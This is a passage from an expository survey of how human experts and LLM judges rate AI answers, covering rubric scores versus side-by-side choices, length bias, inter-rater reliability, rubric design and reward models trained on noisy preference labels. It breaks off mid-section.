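Pooling the lawyers' judgments explains why side-by-side choices lead rubric scores by 0.758 on rank correlation but by only 12.7 percentage points on individual judgments. If 17 lawyers err independently and each has a 66.9% chance of favoring the higher level, a majority will favor it about 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, a majority will favor it only about 64% of the time.

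The rank correlation also ignores margins. With three levels it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 (barring ties), and a task scores 1 whether the lawyers favored the better answers by one vote or unanimously. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend the win rate for measuring how well one lawyer does on one pair, which makes it the relevant figure for a dataset with a single label per pair.

Even so, the gap in win rates is larger than it looks. The choices beat chance by 16.9 points and the rubric scores by 4.2. By the inverse-square rule given earlier for random errors, a developer would need roughly 16 times as many rubric comparisons to establish the same order. (The exact multiple is very uncertain, because 4.2 points is a small margin to estimate.)

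### The better answer was nearly always the longer one

In 99.3% of the pairs, the higher-level answer was longer. "Excellent" answers were typically about twice as long as "intermediate" ones. The lawyers can't have picked the longer answer every time, or they would have matched the intended order almost perfectly. But length could still have swayed many of their choices.

Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing which answer was longer. Twelve lawyers returned to judge pairs they had seen before. The "excellent" answer was unchanged, but Claude had rewritten the other answer to be longer by about as many words as it had been shorter. For example, if the "excellent" answer had 2,000 words and the other had 1,000, the rewritten answer had about 3,000. Over 300 such judgments, the win rate of the "excellent" answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

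To divide the original advantage into a part associated with length and a part that isn't, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

win rate before = 50% + other differences + length

win rate after = 50% + other differences − length

Solving for the two unknowns gives 13.3 points for length and 7.0 for everything else. About two thirds of the advantage over chance was associated with length. If length had been balanced, the "excellent" answers would have won 57.0% of the time. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, but the two figures cover different sets of pairs, and nobody scored the rewritten answers with the rubrics. The estimate is also uncertain, since the share of the advantage unrelated to length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

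Preferring longer memos can be reasonable in legal work, since a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out. The rewritten competitors may also have gained useful analysis along with the extra words. But in the original data, the size of the length gap hardly mattered. Lawyers favored the higher level in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% of those with the largest. If they had been rewarding the additional analysis, we would expect larger gaps to affect their choices more.

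### Did the rubrics miss quality, or was there little to find?

When answers from different levels were compared on a given criterion, they received the same points about three quarters of the time. In comparisons of "excellent" with "good" answers, the "excellent" answer got more points 13.3% of the time and fewer 11.1% of the time. The lawyers' total scores were spread over the whole range, so the ties weren't due to every answer having nearly full marks. Answers often failed criteria, but at similar rates at all three levels.

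One explanation is that the rubrics were poor. They were supplied ready-made, and a different set or better wording might have separated the levels. But their subject matter was not obviously wrong, since 80% of the 84 criteria in five of the rubrics concerned one of the six qualities named in the prompts, most often completeness.

The prompts may instead have changed things that a sound rubric should ignore. One task asks which form a company must file when shareholders contest a proposal, and its rubric has two criteria. Suppose an "intermediate" answer names the right form in one paragraph, and an "excellent" one names it and adds a page on related rules. A lawyer comparing them may well prefer the second, but the rubric would give both full marks, which is reasonable if the client only needed to know which form to file.

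The choices were more accurate than the rubric scores only if the "excellent" answers really were better, and there is little independent evidence that they were. An attorney with over 30 years of experience found the variation realistic. GPT-5.4 preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 pairs, and "good" to "intermediate" in 67. But GPT-5.4 also compared the answers side by side, so any weakness in the lawyers' choices could also affect its preferences.

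The choices of the most experienced lawyers give another reason for doubt. Lawyers with 20 years or more of practice favored the higher level in only 56% of their choices, compared with about 74% for those with up to seven years. The senior group had just seven lawyers, so this difference may be chance. Or senior lawyers may have valued something the prompts had not varied, such as getting to the point.

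### How far the lawyers agreed with one another

The study can't show whether lawyers agree more when they score answers with a rubric or when they choose between two answers side by side. Each answer had 50 versions, so two lawyers seldom saw the same text. Rubric scores overlapped 206 times, with a reliability of 0.442, but only three side-by-side comparisons involved the same pair of answers.

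Yang and colleagues could measure whether two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task favored the same level, usually after reading different texts. The lawyers agreed 55.3% of the time. Two people who each had an independent 66.9% chance of favoring the higher level would agree 55.7% of the time, so the lawyers show no sign of agreement beyond their shared tendency to favor that level. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices in 66.2% of cases, which is higher because a majority varies less than one lawyer's choice.

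Some of this disagreement must come from real differences between the texts. Still, a rank correlation of 0.908 doesn't mean that one lawyer's choice is a dependable label.

### The same gap with LLM judges

Eight LLM judges also followed the intended order more often when they compared answers than when they applied the rubrics. GPT-5.4 had a win rate of 59.9% when comparing answers and 42.7% when applying the rubrics, while Claude Opus 4.8 had win rates of 89.0% and 46.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the intended order much more closely than the lawyers did. This doesn't make it a better judge of legal work, since the answers came from an earlier Claude model and the better answer was almost always longer.

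GPT-5.4's rubric scores matched the intended order less often than chance because of the deductions. Its average award rose from 9.4 points for "intermediate" answers to 10.3 for "excellent" ones, but its average deduction grew from 1.9 to 3.0. Longer answers contain more text to find fault with. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked "excellent" above "intermediate" on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Leaving out the deductions made little difference for the lawyers. If the longer answers did contain more errors, GPT-5.4 was right to deduct more points, and the intended order was wrong.

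### Thurstone's idea and its record with essays

Comparative judgment, the method behind the choices, goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that the quality a person perceives in an item varies over time around a stable average. When people compare two items, they pick whichever seems better at that moment. The closer the averages, the more often the worse item wins, so we can infer the distance between two items from how often each wins. An item that wins 84% of the time is ahead by one standard deviation of the perceived differences. The earlier normal model for converting reliability into agreement uses the same idea, and the Bradley–Terry formula replaces the normal curve with a similar one.

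Education researchers use comparative judgment to grade work that is hard to score with a rubric. Judges compare many pairs of essays, and a statistical model turns the results into a score for each essay. Advocates argue that people are poor at absolute judgments and good at relative ones.

A reanalysis by Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, casts doubt on that explanation. One group of examiners had compared 150 English exam essays in random pairs, and another group of 17 had marked them in the ordinary way. Scores from the comparisons predicted students' other English results better than a single examiner's marks did. Benton and Gallacher then replaced every real comparison with an artificial one by taking the marks that one examiner had given both essays and declaring the essay with the higher mark the winner. Scores built from these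 artificial comparisons predicted the other results about as well as the real ones. The comparisons had predicted results better than a single examiner's marks because a model combined about 13 judgments of each essay, not because the judgments were relative.

This can't explain the JudgmentBench result. Both methods had about 17 judgments per cell, and each lawyer scored all three levels, so differences in strictness canceled out of the averages. The rubrics still failed to recover the order of the levels. Either the legal rubrics were worse than the examiners' mark scheme, or the prompts varied something that the rubrics did not measure.

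Comparing essays was indeed faster than marking them. Comparing two essays took 3.5 minutes, while Benton and Gallacher estimate from a questionnaire that marking one took about seven.

### Inflated reliability

Early studies of comparative judgment reported very high reliability. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays and found a reliability of 0.97. The method was adaptive, meaning that software used earlier results to pair essays of similar rank.

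The usual coefficient, scale separation reliability, is the share of the variance in the scores that isn't error:

reliability = (variance of scores − average squared error) / variance of scores

With a variance of 4 and an error of 1, reliability is 0.75. Adaptive pairing can inflate the variance. An essay that wins its first comparisons by luck is then compared mostly with other early winners, and seldom with the early losers that might have beaten it, so the gap created by luck remains in the scores. If this raises the variance to 9 and the estimated error stays at 1, reliability rises to 0.89 although the judging is no better. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that purely random choices can produce reliabilities above 0.8.

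Adaptive pairing also inflated reliability coefficients for real essays. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports a reliability of 0.97 with adaptive pairing, but 0.82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other. A separate study with random pairs had a reliability of 0.70, yet its scores correlated slightly better with the chief examiner's marks.

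Random pairing avoids this inflation, but readers can still mistake the coefficients for the reliability of a single judgment. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 datasets and found a median scale separation reliability of 0.91. When they split each dataset's judges into two groups, the median correlation between the groups' scores was 0.79. Both figures describe scores built from many comparisons. As a rough guide, the Spearman–Brown formula converts a reliability of 0.70 from 13 judgments per essay into about 0.15 for one judgment. The essay studies therefore support collecting many comparisons of each answer, which preference datasets with one label per pair lack.

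### When a comparison magnifies the surface

Seeing two answers together also makes small differences easier to notice, whether or not they matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), using four older Llama and Qwen models as judges. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. This reversed 35% of preferences when the judge compared the answers directly, but only 9% when it scored each one separately.

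In another test, both answers in each pair followed the same formatting instructions equally well, which a program could verify. When judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the answers side by side, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties, and evidently chose between equal answers based on style.

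Separate scores registered real faults, so the rewriting's small effect on them can't be explained only by their being too coarse. When one answer broke some of the instructions, separate scoring usually identified the better answer, even after the worse one had been made more assertive. Direct comparison became much less accurate after that change, especially when the worse answer broke just one or two of the three instructions.

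Tripathi and colleagues used no human raters, and obeying a formatting rule is far simpler than judging a legal memo. But their finding fits the result Yang and colleagues got when they reversed the lengths. The lawyers couldn't declare a tie, so length may have decided close pairs.

### An hour per comparison

Experts still disagree when they take more time and care. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare finished work, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents, without telling them whether a person or an AI model had produced it. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

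Those percentages include partial credit for ties. A verdict counts as 1 if the expert prefers the AI's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 if they see a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the absolute difference between two verdicts, so an expert who sees a tie half agrees with anyone who chose a side. If there were no ties and wins were evenly split, 70.8% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42.

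The true kappa is probably lower, because many models lost most of their comparisons, which raises chance agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues note that agreement was highest for the less capable models. They say they left out kappa and Krippendorff's alpha because verdicts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are ordinal. That isn't a strong reason, since weighted kappa and alpha can both handle ordered scales.

In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and stood out for its formatting and layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. As in the earlier example of accuracy and warmth, experts who agreed on both points could still have preferred different models, and their side-by-side choices would not show that agreement.

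### Two changes made at once

JudgmentBench is strong evidence against the general claim that structure improves expert feedback. Scoring by criteria took the lawyers more than twice as long as choosing between answers, and the researchers learned very little from the scores about which answer was meant to be better. The study is weaker evidence for holistic judgment, because the two methods differed in two ways. Lawyers with a rubric read one answer at a time and applied stated criteria, while lawyers making choices saw two answers and judged them as a whole. Either difference could have produced the result.

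Separating the two also requires the other combinations. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used one of them, giving LLM judges a rubric and two pieces of work on GDPval tasks and having them pick the better one. Pairs of judges agreed in 72.3% to 77.2% of cases.

| | One answer at a time | Two answers side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Judged as a whole | An overall score | Choices in JudgmentBench and GDPval |
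| Judged by stated criteria | Rubric scores in JudgmentBench | Verdicts in *Joules-to-GDP* |

The agreement among those LLM judges doesn't show whether the rubric helped, because they were never run without it. Yang and colleagues suggest that human experts also use a rubric to help them compare answers rather than to score them. A lawyer could check both memos for the required points and then choose between them, so a missing deadline would be recorded even if the lawyer chose the longer memo. To test this, researchers would need to have the same lawyers score answers individually and compare them side by side, each with and without the rubric, using answers of equal length.

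## Which changes to a rubric raise agreement

The lawyers in JudgmentBench used ready-made rubrics, and better-written ones might have worked better. Several studies have tested which edits to a rubric raise agreement, but most measured how well language models agreed with one another or with existing human scores. An edit that helps a model reproduce a teacher's marks may not help two physicians agree when they have different ideas of good care, so it matters who did the rating in each experiment.

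### Clearer instructions for human experts

*Multimodal RewardBench* had three hired expert annotators judge each AI answer to a question about an image. In pilot rounds, some annotators reported faults that depended on questions nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The revised instructions told annotators to look for major errors and major omissions. A caption that says only "this is a photo of a person" now counted as inadequate, even though it contains nothing false.

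All three annotators agreed about correctness on 61% of answers before the changes and 75% afterwards. For side-by-side comparisons, "non-disagreement" rose from 63% to 75%. Agreement between any two annotators about correctness rose from 74% to 83%, since one of the three possible pairs still agrees when annotators split two to one. If correct and incorrect answers were equally common, kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.67.

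This is the most direct evidence that wording can help human experts agree, but it compares earlier pilots with later ones, so practice or easier items could explain some of the gain. Annotators who stop reporting doubtful faults will also agree more, even if some of those faults were real. The new instructions settled whether omissions count, but annotators still had to decide which ones were major.

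### Splitting a verdict into criteria

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as graders of school essays and of AI answers to written instructions. People had already scored all the texts, and the researchers edited only the rubrics that the models received. They measured agreement between the human and model scores with Kendall's tau.

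For the instruction task, three experts scored each answer overall from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it followed each part of the instruction. GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.536 with the experts' overall scores. When GPT-4o answered the yes-or-no questions, its share of "yes" answers had a tau of 0.464 with the experts' share if each question had a separate prompt, but only 0.167 if one prompt contained all the questions. Llama's results followed the same pattern.

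The models answered "yes" far too often when given all the questions at once. Huynh and colleagues suspect that an early impression of the text influenced the later answers. People may do something similar, like the psychiatrist whose scores for empathy and boundaries were nearly interchangeable. An expert could judge every answer on one criterion before starting on the next, but Huynh and colleagues did not test this on people.

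*RubricsTree* (2026) appears to contradict them. It replaced an overall automated score for health chatbots with a tree of yes-or-no criteria, and the ICC between the automated scores and those of six health experts rose from 0.291 to 0.876. However, another panel had curated the criteria, so the improvement may come from their content rather than from splitting the score. The result also shows only that the automated scores moved closer to the experts' scores, not that the experts agreed more with one another.

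*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) comes closer to testing splitting alone. Han and Kim used a language model to split existing rubrics into sub-criteria, which they gave to five LLM judges. On news summaries, the judges' agreement fell slightly, from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.556. It hardly changed on chat dialogues, and a small drop on medical answers could have been chance.

A criterion's subject seems to affect agreement more than splitting does. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), two LLM judges applied 931 yes-or-no criteria to AI research reports. They disagreed on about 28% of verdicts for criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% for criteria about listing items or depth of coverage.

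### Scoring the parts before the whole

Raters can also score separate aspects first and then give the overall verdict themselves. Quan (2024) tried this early on in *DMoERM*, after research showed that language models reason more accurately when they write out intermediate steps. Quan randomly divided 200 pairs of AI-written texts into two groups. For one group, three annotators chose the better text in each pair. For the other, they first scored each text on fit to the request, expressiveness, readability, logic and richness of content, and then gave an overall preference.

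The annotators agreed more on each of the five aspects than on direct overall choices, and their final preferences also agreed more when they had scored the aspects first. Nothing indicates that the annotators were experts, and the two groups contained different texts. If each group had 100 pairs and agreement was around 70%, a gap of up to about nine percentage points could be due to chance.

The effect may occur because a rater who has just scored logic is less likely to forget about it. But scoring the parts doesn't tell raters how to weigh them, so the extra step should help most when raters would otherwise overlook something, and least when they have different priorities.

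### Fewer points on the scale

Raters give identical scores more often when they have fewer scores to choose from. Suppose one expert gives five answers the scores 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1, and another gives them 4, 5, 3, 1 and 2. They never give the same score. If a score of 4 or 5 counts as a pass, they agree on four of the five answers. But they still disagree about which of the first two answers is better, and that disagreement would appear in a preference label but not in the pass marks.

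Rao and Callison-Burch measured how well Gemini 3 Flash reproduced reference labels for 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The model matched the label exactly in 87% of cases for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, and in 38% to 58% of cases for four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness. On those four, it was within one step of the label in 85% to 93% of cases. Naturalness, which also has ordered levels, scored higher than factual accuracy on measures that allow for chance and near misses, with a weighted kappa of 0.719 compared with an ordinary kappa of 0.642.

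Rao and Callison-Burch warn against using these results to rank types of scale, because the questions differed as well as the scales. A fair test would have the same experts judge the same quality twice, once as yes or no and once on five points, and then compare how often they put two answers in the same order on each scale. Short scales would be at a disadvantage in this test because they produce more ties.

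### Examples, context and length

Examples of scored answers usually help models grade slightly better. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade students' chemistry answers, which people had already marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7% when the prompt included five graded examples. The examples corrected 54 of the 819 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found a similar gain when LLM judges graded reports by AI research agents. Adding concrete examples to the criteria brought the judges 3% to 4% closer to human verdicts with two answer options and 2% to 3% closer with three.

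Huynh and colleagues added three scored examples and some extra context to rubrics that each covered one aspect of an essay. For word choice on one essay topic, GPT-4o's agreement with the human scores rose from 0.452 to 0.554, while Llama's fell from 0.547 to 0.507. Because they added the examples and context together, the effect of the context alone is unknown. On the instruction task, the additions made little difference to either model. The example essays answered the same question as the essays being graded, but the examples for the instruction task came with different yes-or-no questions, so an example probably helps only if it shows how to apply the criterion being graded.

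More examples do not always raise agreement. The original rubrics for overall essay scores came with 10 to 18 examples. When Huynh and colleagues cut these to three, GPT-4o's agreement fell on two essay topics and rose on the third. The original examples for the two topics where it fell had included explanations of the scores, which may have been what helped.

Lengthening criteria can lower agreement. *ResearchRubrics* reports that agreement between LLM judges and people dropped by 15% to 20% when a language model expanded human-written criteria with qualifiers and further examples. The researchers suspect that the additions changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. Han and Kim's results support this explanation. They also had a model rewrite rubrics but told it not to introduce new ideas, and agreement with people changed by less than 0.01. However, the two studies used different models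 and tasks.

Huynh and colleagues also offer rubric complexity as an explanation. Splitting the verdict helped GPT-4o on the essay topic with the most complicated overall rubric, but not consistently on the two topics with simpler ones. Their explanation rests on three rubrics, which also differed in other ways.

### Clarifying disputed clauses without human labels

When several LLM judges disagree about a clause in a rubric, the clause may be ambiguous. A developer could have a model find and rewrite such clauses without paying experts for new labels. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They committed their hypotheses and analysis rules to a version-controlled protocol before the evaluation.

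The judges first applied each sub-criterion to a small set of practice items. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the clauses with the most disagreement, using the disputed items and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it added examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed. Han and Kim counted a change in agreement among the judges as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

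| Texts | Agreement among judges: edited minus original rubric | Agreement among judges: disputed clauses edited minus other clauses edited | Agreement with people: edited minus original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| Chat dialogues | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The first two columns of figures are differences in alpha. The last column uses a different measure for each dataset, so its rows can't be compared. Only the gains among judges on news summaries met the criterion for an effect. Agreement with the human experts who had scored the summaries did not detectably change (95% CI −0.037 to 0.021).

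The middle column shows a control condition that Han and Kim used to test whether the gain of 0.069 came merely from adding examples or tidying the wording. They had the same editor rewrite an equal number of clauses, chosen at random from those it had not selected as disputed. Across all three datasets, these clauses received more examples than the disputed ones, 16 against 12. Agreement on the summaries still stayed close to its original level, so the gain came from choosing the disputed clauses.

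Judges using the control rubric also agreed slightly better with the experts than judges using the rubric with clarified disputed clauses (tau of 0.516 against 0.494). That difference could be chance, but clarification might also push judges away from experts. Suppose a summary should contain only important information under the rubric, and the judges disagree about whether a bystander's quotation is important. The editor rules that it isn't, and all five judges now agree. If the experts had accepted such quotations, the judges have become more consistent but less accurate. The editor can't tell from the judges' disagreement which reading the experts had in mind. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what the clauses should mean.

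Clarification could still help on the other two datasets. On HealthBench, the editor changed only five of 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the items. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, so a more varied panel might have responded differently.

Some wording problems can be fixed without collecting more labels. One HealthBench criterion passes an answer only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer containing only questions failed this criterion, then marked it as met. A tired physician could make the same mistake. A developer could prevent it by asking whether the answer requests more information, then reversing the score.

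### Dropping disputed criteria

Instead of rewriting a disputed criterion, a developer can delete it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, propose a rule based only on agreement among LLM judges. For each criterion, they count the outputs on which all judges gave the same verdict and calculate:

score = (1 + outputs with full agreement) / (2 + all outputs)

In their strictest setting, they keep a criterion if its score is at least 0.80. With ten outputs, a criterion scores 0.83 if the judges all agree on nine and 0.75 if they all agree on eight, so it is kept with one disagreement but dropped with two. An older rule kept a criterion only if the judges agreed on every output. That is very strict, because three judges who each err independently 5% of the time would agree on all ten outputs only 21% of the time.

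On the legal answers from JudgmentBench, the filter raised kappa between the judges' majority verdict and human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743. On two types of financial report task, kappa rose from 0.85 to 0.97 and from 0.88 to 0.97, but the reference verdicts for those tasks also came from a language model. If a filter removes the criteria on which models disagree, the remaining verdicts will match another model's better.

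The filter also made the rubrics cover much less. It discarded more than half the criteria for both types of financial task, keeping 286 of 624 for the first and 81 of 195 for the second. A rubric for a legal memo, for example, might have four criteria: names the correct form, gives the deadline, answers the strongest counterargument, and recommends a course that suits the client. If the judges agree only on the first two, the filter removes the others, and a memo with the right form and deadline gets full marks even if its advice would harm the client.

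It is unclear whether the filter often discards such important criteria, but the disagreement over critical analysis in Rao and Callison-Burch's data is a reason to worry. On the legal answers, a criterion's score was also only weakly correlated (0.127) with how well the judges matched people on it. The judges considered criteria met 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for the human raters, and a filter based on agreement cannot detect leniency that all judges share. It would be safer to use the score to decide which criteria an expert should review than to delete criteria automatically.

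### Two rubrics built with clinicians

Clinicians have reached good agreement on VERA-MH, a rubric for how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026), six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three rating each one. They judged whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, confirmed it, guided the person to human care, was supportive and respected the limits of AI. Alpha was 0.77 across all five dimensions, and two clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time.

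The clinicians filled in a form with 30 defined items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, rather than turning an overall impression into a number. The rubric described the levels for each dimension: best practice, suboptimal but low potential for harm, high potential for harm, and not relevant. The most serious fault determined the rating, so clinicians did not have to decide whether a warm tone made up for a missing crisis line. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), the rubric covers only safety, not effectiveness, which also removes many questions about what makes a good conversation.

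The clinicians trained and practised beforehand, and the researchers checked their agreement and gave feedback after every 30 conversations. This preparation seems to have helped. In an earlier trial, described in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians with only limited training gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time. But the rubric also changed between the two studies, so the improvement can't be credited to training alone. Training on a vague scale may achieve little, since the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had also practised together for 90 minutes.

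The alpha of 0.77 should be read with some caution. Clinicians rated more than half of the cases as high potential for harm on confirming risk but very few on noticing it, and pooling dimensions with such different ratings raises alpha, as pooling factors did for the psychiatrists. All six clinicians also worked for the same company, whose policies may have given them similar standards. Even so, in 63 of 229 disagreements between two clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". That can happen when a single serious fault decides the rating and only one clinician sees it.

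In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026) presented a shorter rubric of seven yes-or-no questions about answers to people with delusions or hallucinations. They wrote the questions in consultation with three psychologists and two psychiatrists, tried them on three practice cases, and refined the definitions that produced poor agreement. Two raters then judged 64 chatbot answers to 16 other cases and reached a kappa of 0.80.

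Neither rater had clinical training, so their agreement shows that people can apply the questions without specialist knowledge, but not that clinicians would endorse the verdicts. Several questions contain the phrase "at any point", so raters don't have to decide how much of a fault is too much. Some vagueness remained, however. The majority verdict of three LLM judges matched the human consensus almost perfectly on whether an answer failed to suggest professional help (kappa 0.97), but poorly on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion (kappa 0.34).

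The choice of questions also settled some clinical disputes in advance. The rubric counts it as a fault if a chatbot challenges or questions a delusion, but Reese and colleagues themselves cite guidelines that encourage clinicians to help patients re-evaluate their beliefs and consider other explanations. A clinician who follows those guidelines might agree with every "yes" on that question and still think some of the chatbot responses marked as faulty were good.

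### Rewriting "sets appropriate boundaries"

The psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries shows how far a rewrite can go. Suppose a person describes heavy drinking to a chatbot. Answer 1 recommends a therapist but doesn't mention that the user is talking to an AI. Answer 2 says that it comes from an AI and not from a professional, but doesn't suggest any other help. Instead of scoring "sets appropriate boundaries" from 1 to 5, psychiatrists A and C now answer four yes-or-no questions. The points in the last two columns are invented to match the views they gave in their interviews:

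| Does the answer … | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Points, A | Points, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| state that it comes from an AI and not a professional? | No | Yes | 0 | 3 |
| suggest professional help? | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| claim to be therapy? | No | No | −2 | −2 |
| tell the user that they have a particular disorder? | No | No | −2 | −2 |

A and C should easily agree on the "yes" and "no" entries. The rewrite removes the confusion the old scale caused by combining reminders and referrals in one level. It also removes any disagreement that arose because one psychiatrist overlooked a sentence.

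A and C still disagree about how much a reminder matters. With A's points, answer 1 wins 2 to 0. With C's points, answer 2 wins 3 to 2, so they would produce opposite preference labels from identical entries. If the developer sets the points, the labels will agree, but only because the developer has decided how much the reminder matters. Someone also has to decide whether a chatbot must repeat the reminder in every reply or give it only once.

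Rubric writers can settle this explicitly, as the VERA-MH team did. VERA-MH classes a missing reminder as suboptimal but with low potential for harm, and failing to provide crisis resources when someone needs them as having high potential for harm. This is closer to A's view than to C's. The psychosis rubric has no question about reminders, and it counts any practical advice other than a referral as a fault, whereas VERA-MH lists coping strategies among its best practices. Suicide risk and psychosis may well call for different answers. But if a chatbot suggested a breathing exercise to someone with both, it would gain credit under VERA-MH and lose credit under the psychosis rubric, even if every rater agreed that it had made the suggestion.

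## Reward models trained on disputed preferences

If a developer doesn't settle a dispute like the one between psychiatrists A and C, the training data will contain opposite labels for the same kind of answer. In theory, random errors only increase the number of labels needed to train a reward model, while stable differences between raters can change which answers it scores higher. Several research teams have trained models on labels they knew to be inconsistent, and their results mostly support this.

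### Early labels with 72% agreement

An early success of RLHF relied on labels that raters often disagreed about. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit post summaries from freelancers, and most pairs were judged only once. When labelers judged the same pair, they agreed 72% of the time, and the OpenAI researchers who ran the project agreed with each other 73% of the time. Yet people preferred summaries from a fairly small model trained on these labels to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries.

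Taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The simple error model used earlier predicts about 79% if everyone's mistakes are independent, so the gain was close to what random errors would produce. Tastes that vary independently from person to person would produce the same result. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected one label per pair, to label as many pairs as possible.

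They also tried to clean the data, without success. Labels that the labelers themselves felt unsure about were less useful than the others, but removing them made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out labels from the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

In an earlier summarization project, labelers liked summaries that copied whole sentences, and the trained model produced summaries that the labelers rated highly but the researchers considered poor. More labels from the same people would not have fixed this, because the labelers and researchers did not share the same standards. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving labelers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback.

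### Adding errors on purpose

Nobody knows exactly how many real preference labels are wrong, because there are no true labels to check them against. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) got around this by training a large reward model on human comparisons and treating its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote pairs of summaries or chat replies, and they labelled the pairs with a controlled share of errors.

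They produced the errors by flipping labels completely at random, by making a wrong label more likely the closer the two scores were, or by adding random noise to each score before comparing them. They then trained the smaller model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly to make preferred replies more probable and rejected ones less so. They measured success by how often the large reward model scored the trained model's output higher than its output from before training.

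When up to 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional ten percentage points of error lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, another ten points of error lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but training on completely random labels made it worse than it was before training. All three kinds of error had about the same effect.

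The cost of random errors, set out earlier, would lead us to expect such a bend. The table converts error rates into agreement between two raters and shows how many perfect labels 10,000 flawed ones would be worth:

| Wrong labels | Agreement between two raters | Kappa | Worth of 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 0.64 | 6,400 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.36 | 3,600 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.16 | 1,600 |
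| 40% | 52% | 0.04 | 400 |
| 45% | 50.5% | 0.01 | 100 |

The three psychiatrists who scored chatbot answers would have agreed on which of two answers was more correct in an estimated 57% to 60% of pairs. If their disagreements were random errors, 28% to 31% of their labels would be wrong, just below the error rate at which performance starts to fall steeply. Their labels would then be more usable than their very low ICCs suggest. But a single scoring model defined the truth in this experiment, so it could not include raters with conflicting views of what makes a good answer, like those the psychiatrists had about disclaimers.

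Gao and colleagues also tested remedies. Penalising the model more heavily for moving away from its starting point did not reduce the damage, and neither did randomly switching off more of its units during training, a common protection against memorising bad data. Keeping only pairs where the large reward model had at least 80% confidence in the winner improved results for both kinds of error that fall mainly on close pairs, even though it discarded more than half the data. This filtering did not help with purely random flips, because they mislabel obvious pairs as often as close ones.

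The filter's confidence estimates came from the same model that determined which labels were correct, an advantage no developer has. Stiennon and colleagues had to rely on labelers' own reports of their confidence, and their filter made results worse. A filter helps only if the benefit of removing wrong labels outweighs the loss of the correct ones it discards.

### Training on agreed or disputed pairs

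An obvious filter keeps only the pairs on which raters agree. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this filter on Reddit comparisons that several people had judged, taken from the 2020 project. In one pair, 22 votes split evenly between two summaries of a question about a road trip, while in another, all 22 went to the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

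Gooding and Mansoor put together four training sets of 2,000 pairs each and trained a reward model on each one. The model trained on a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate on new pairs, and the one trained on the most disputed pairs was clearly the least accurate. They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The figures are rank correlations (Kendall's tau):

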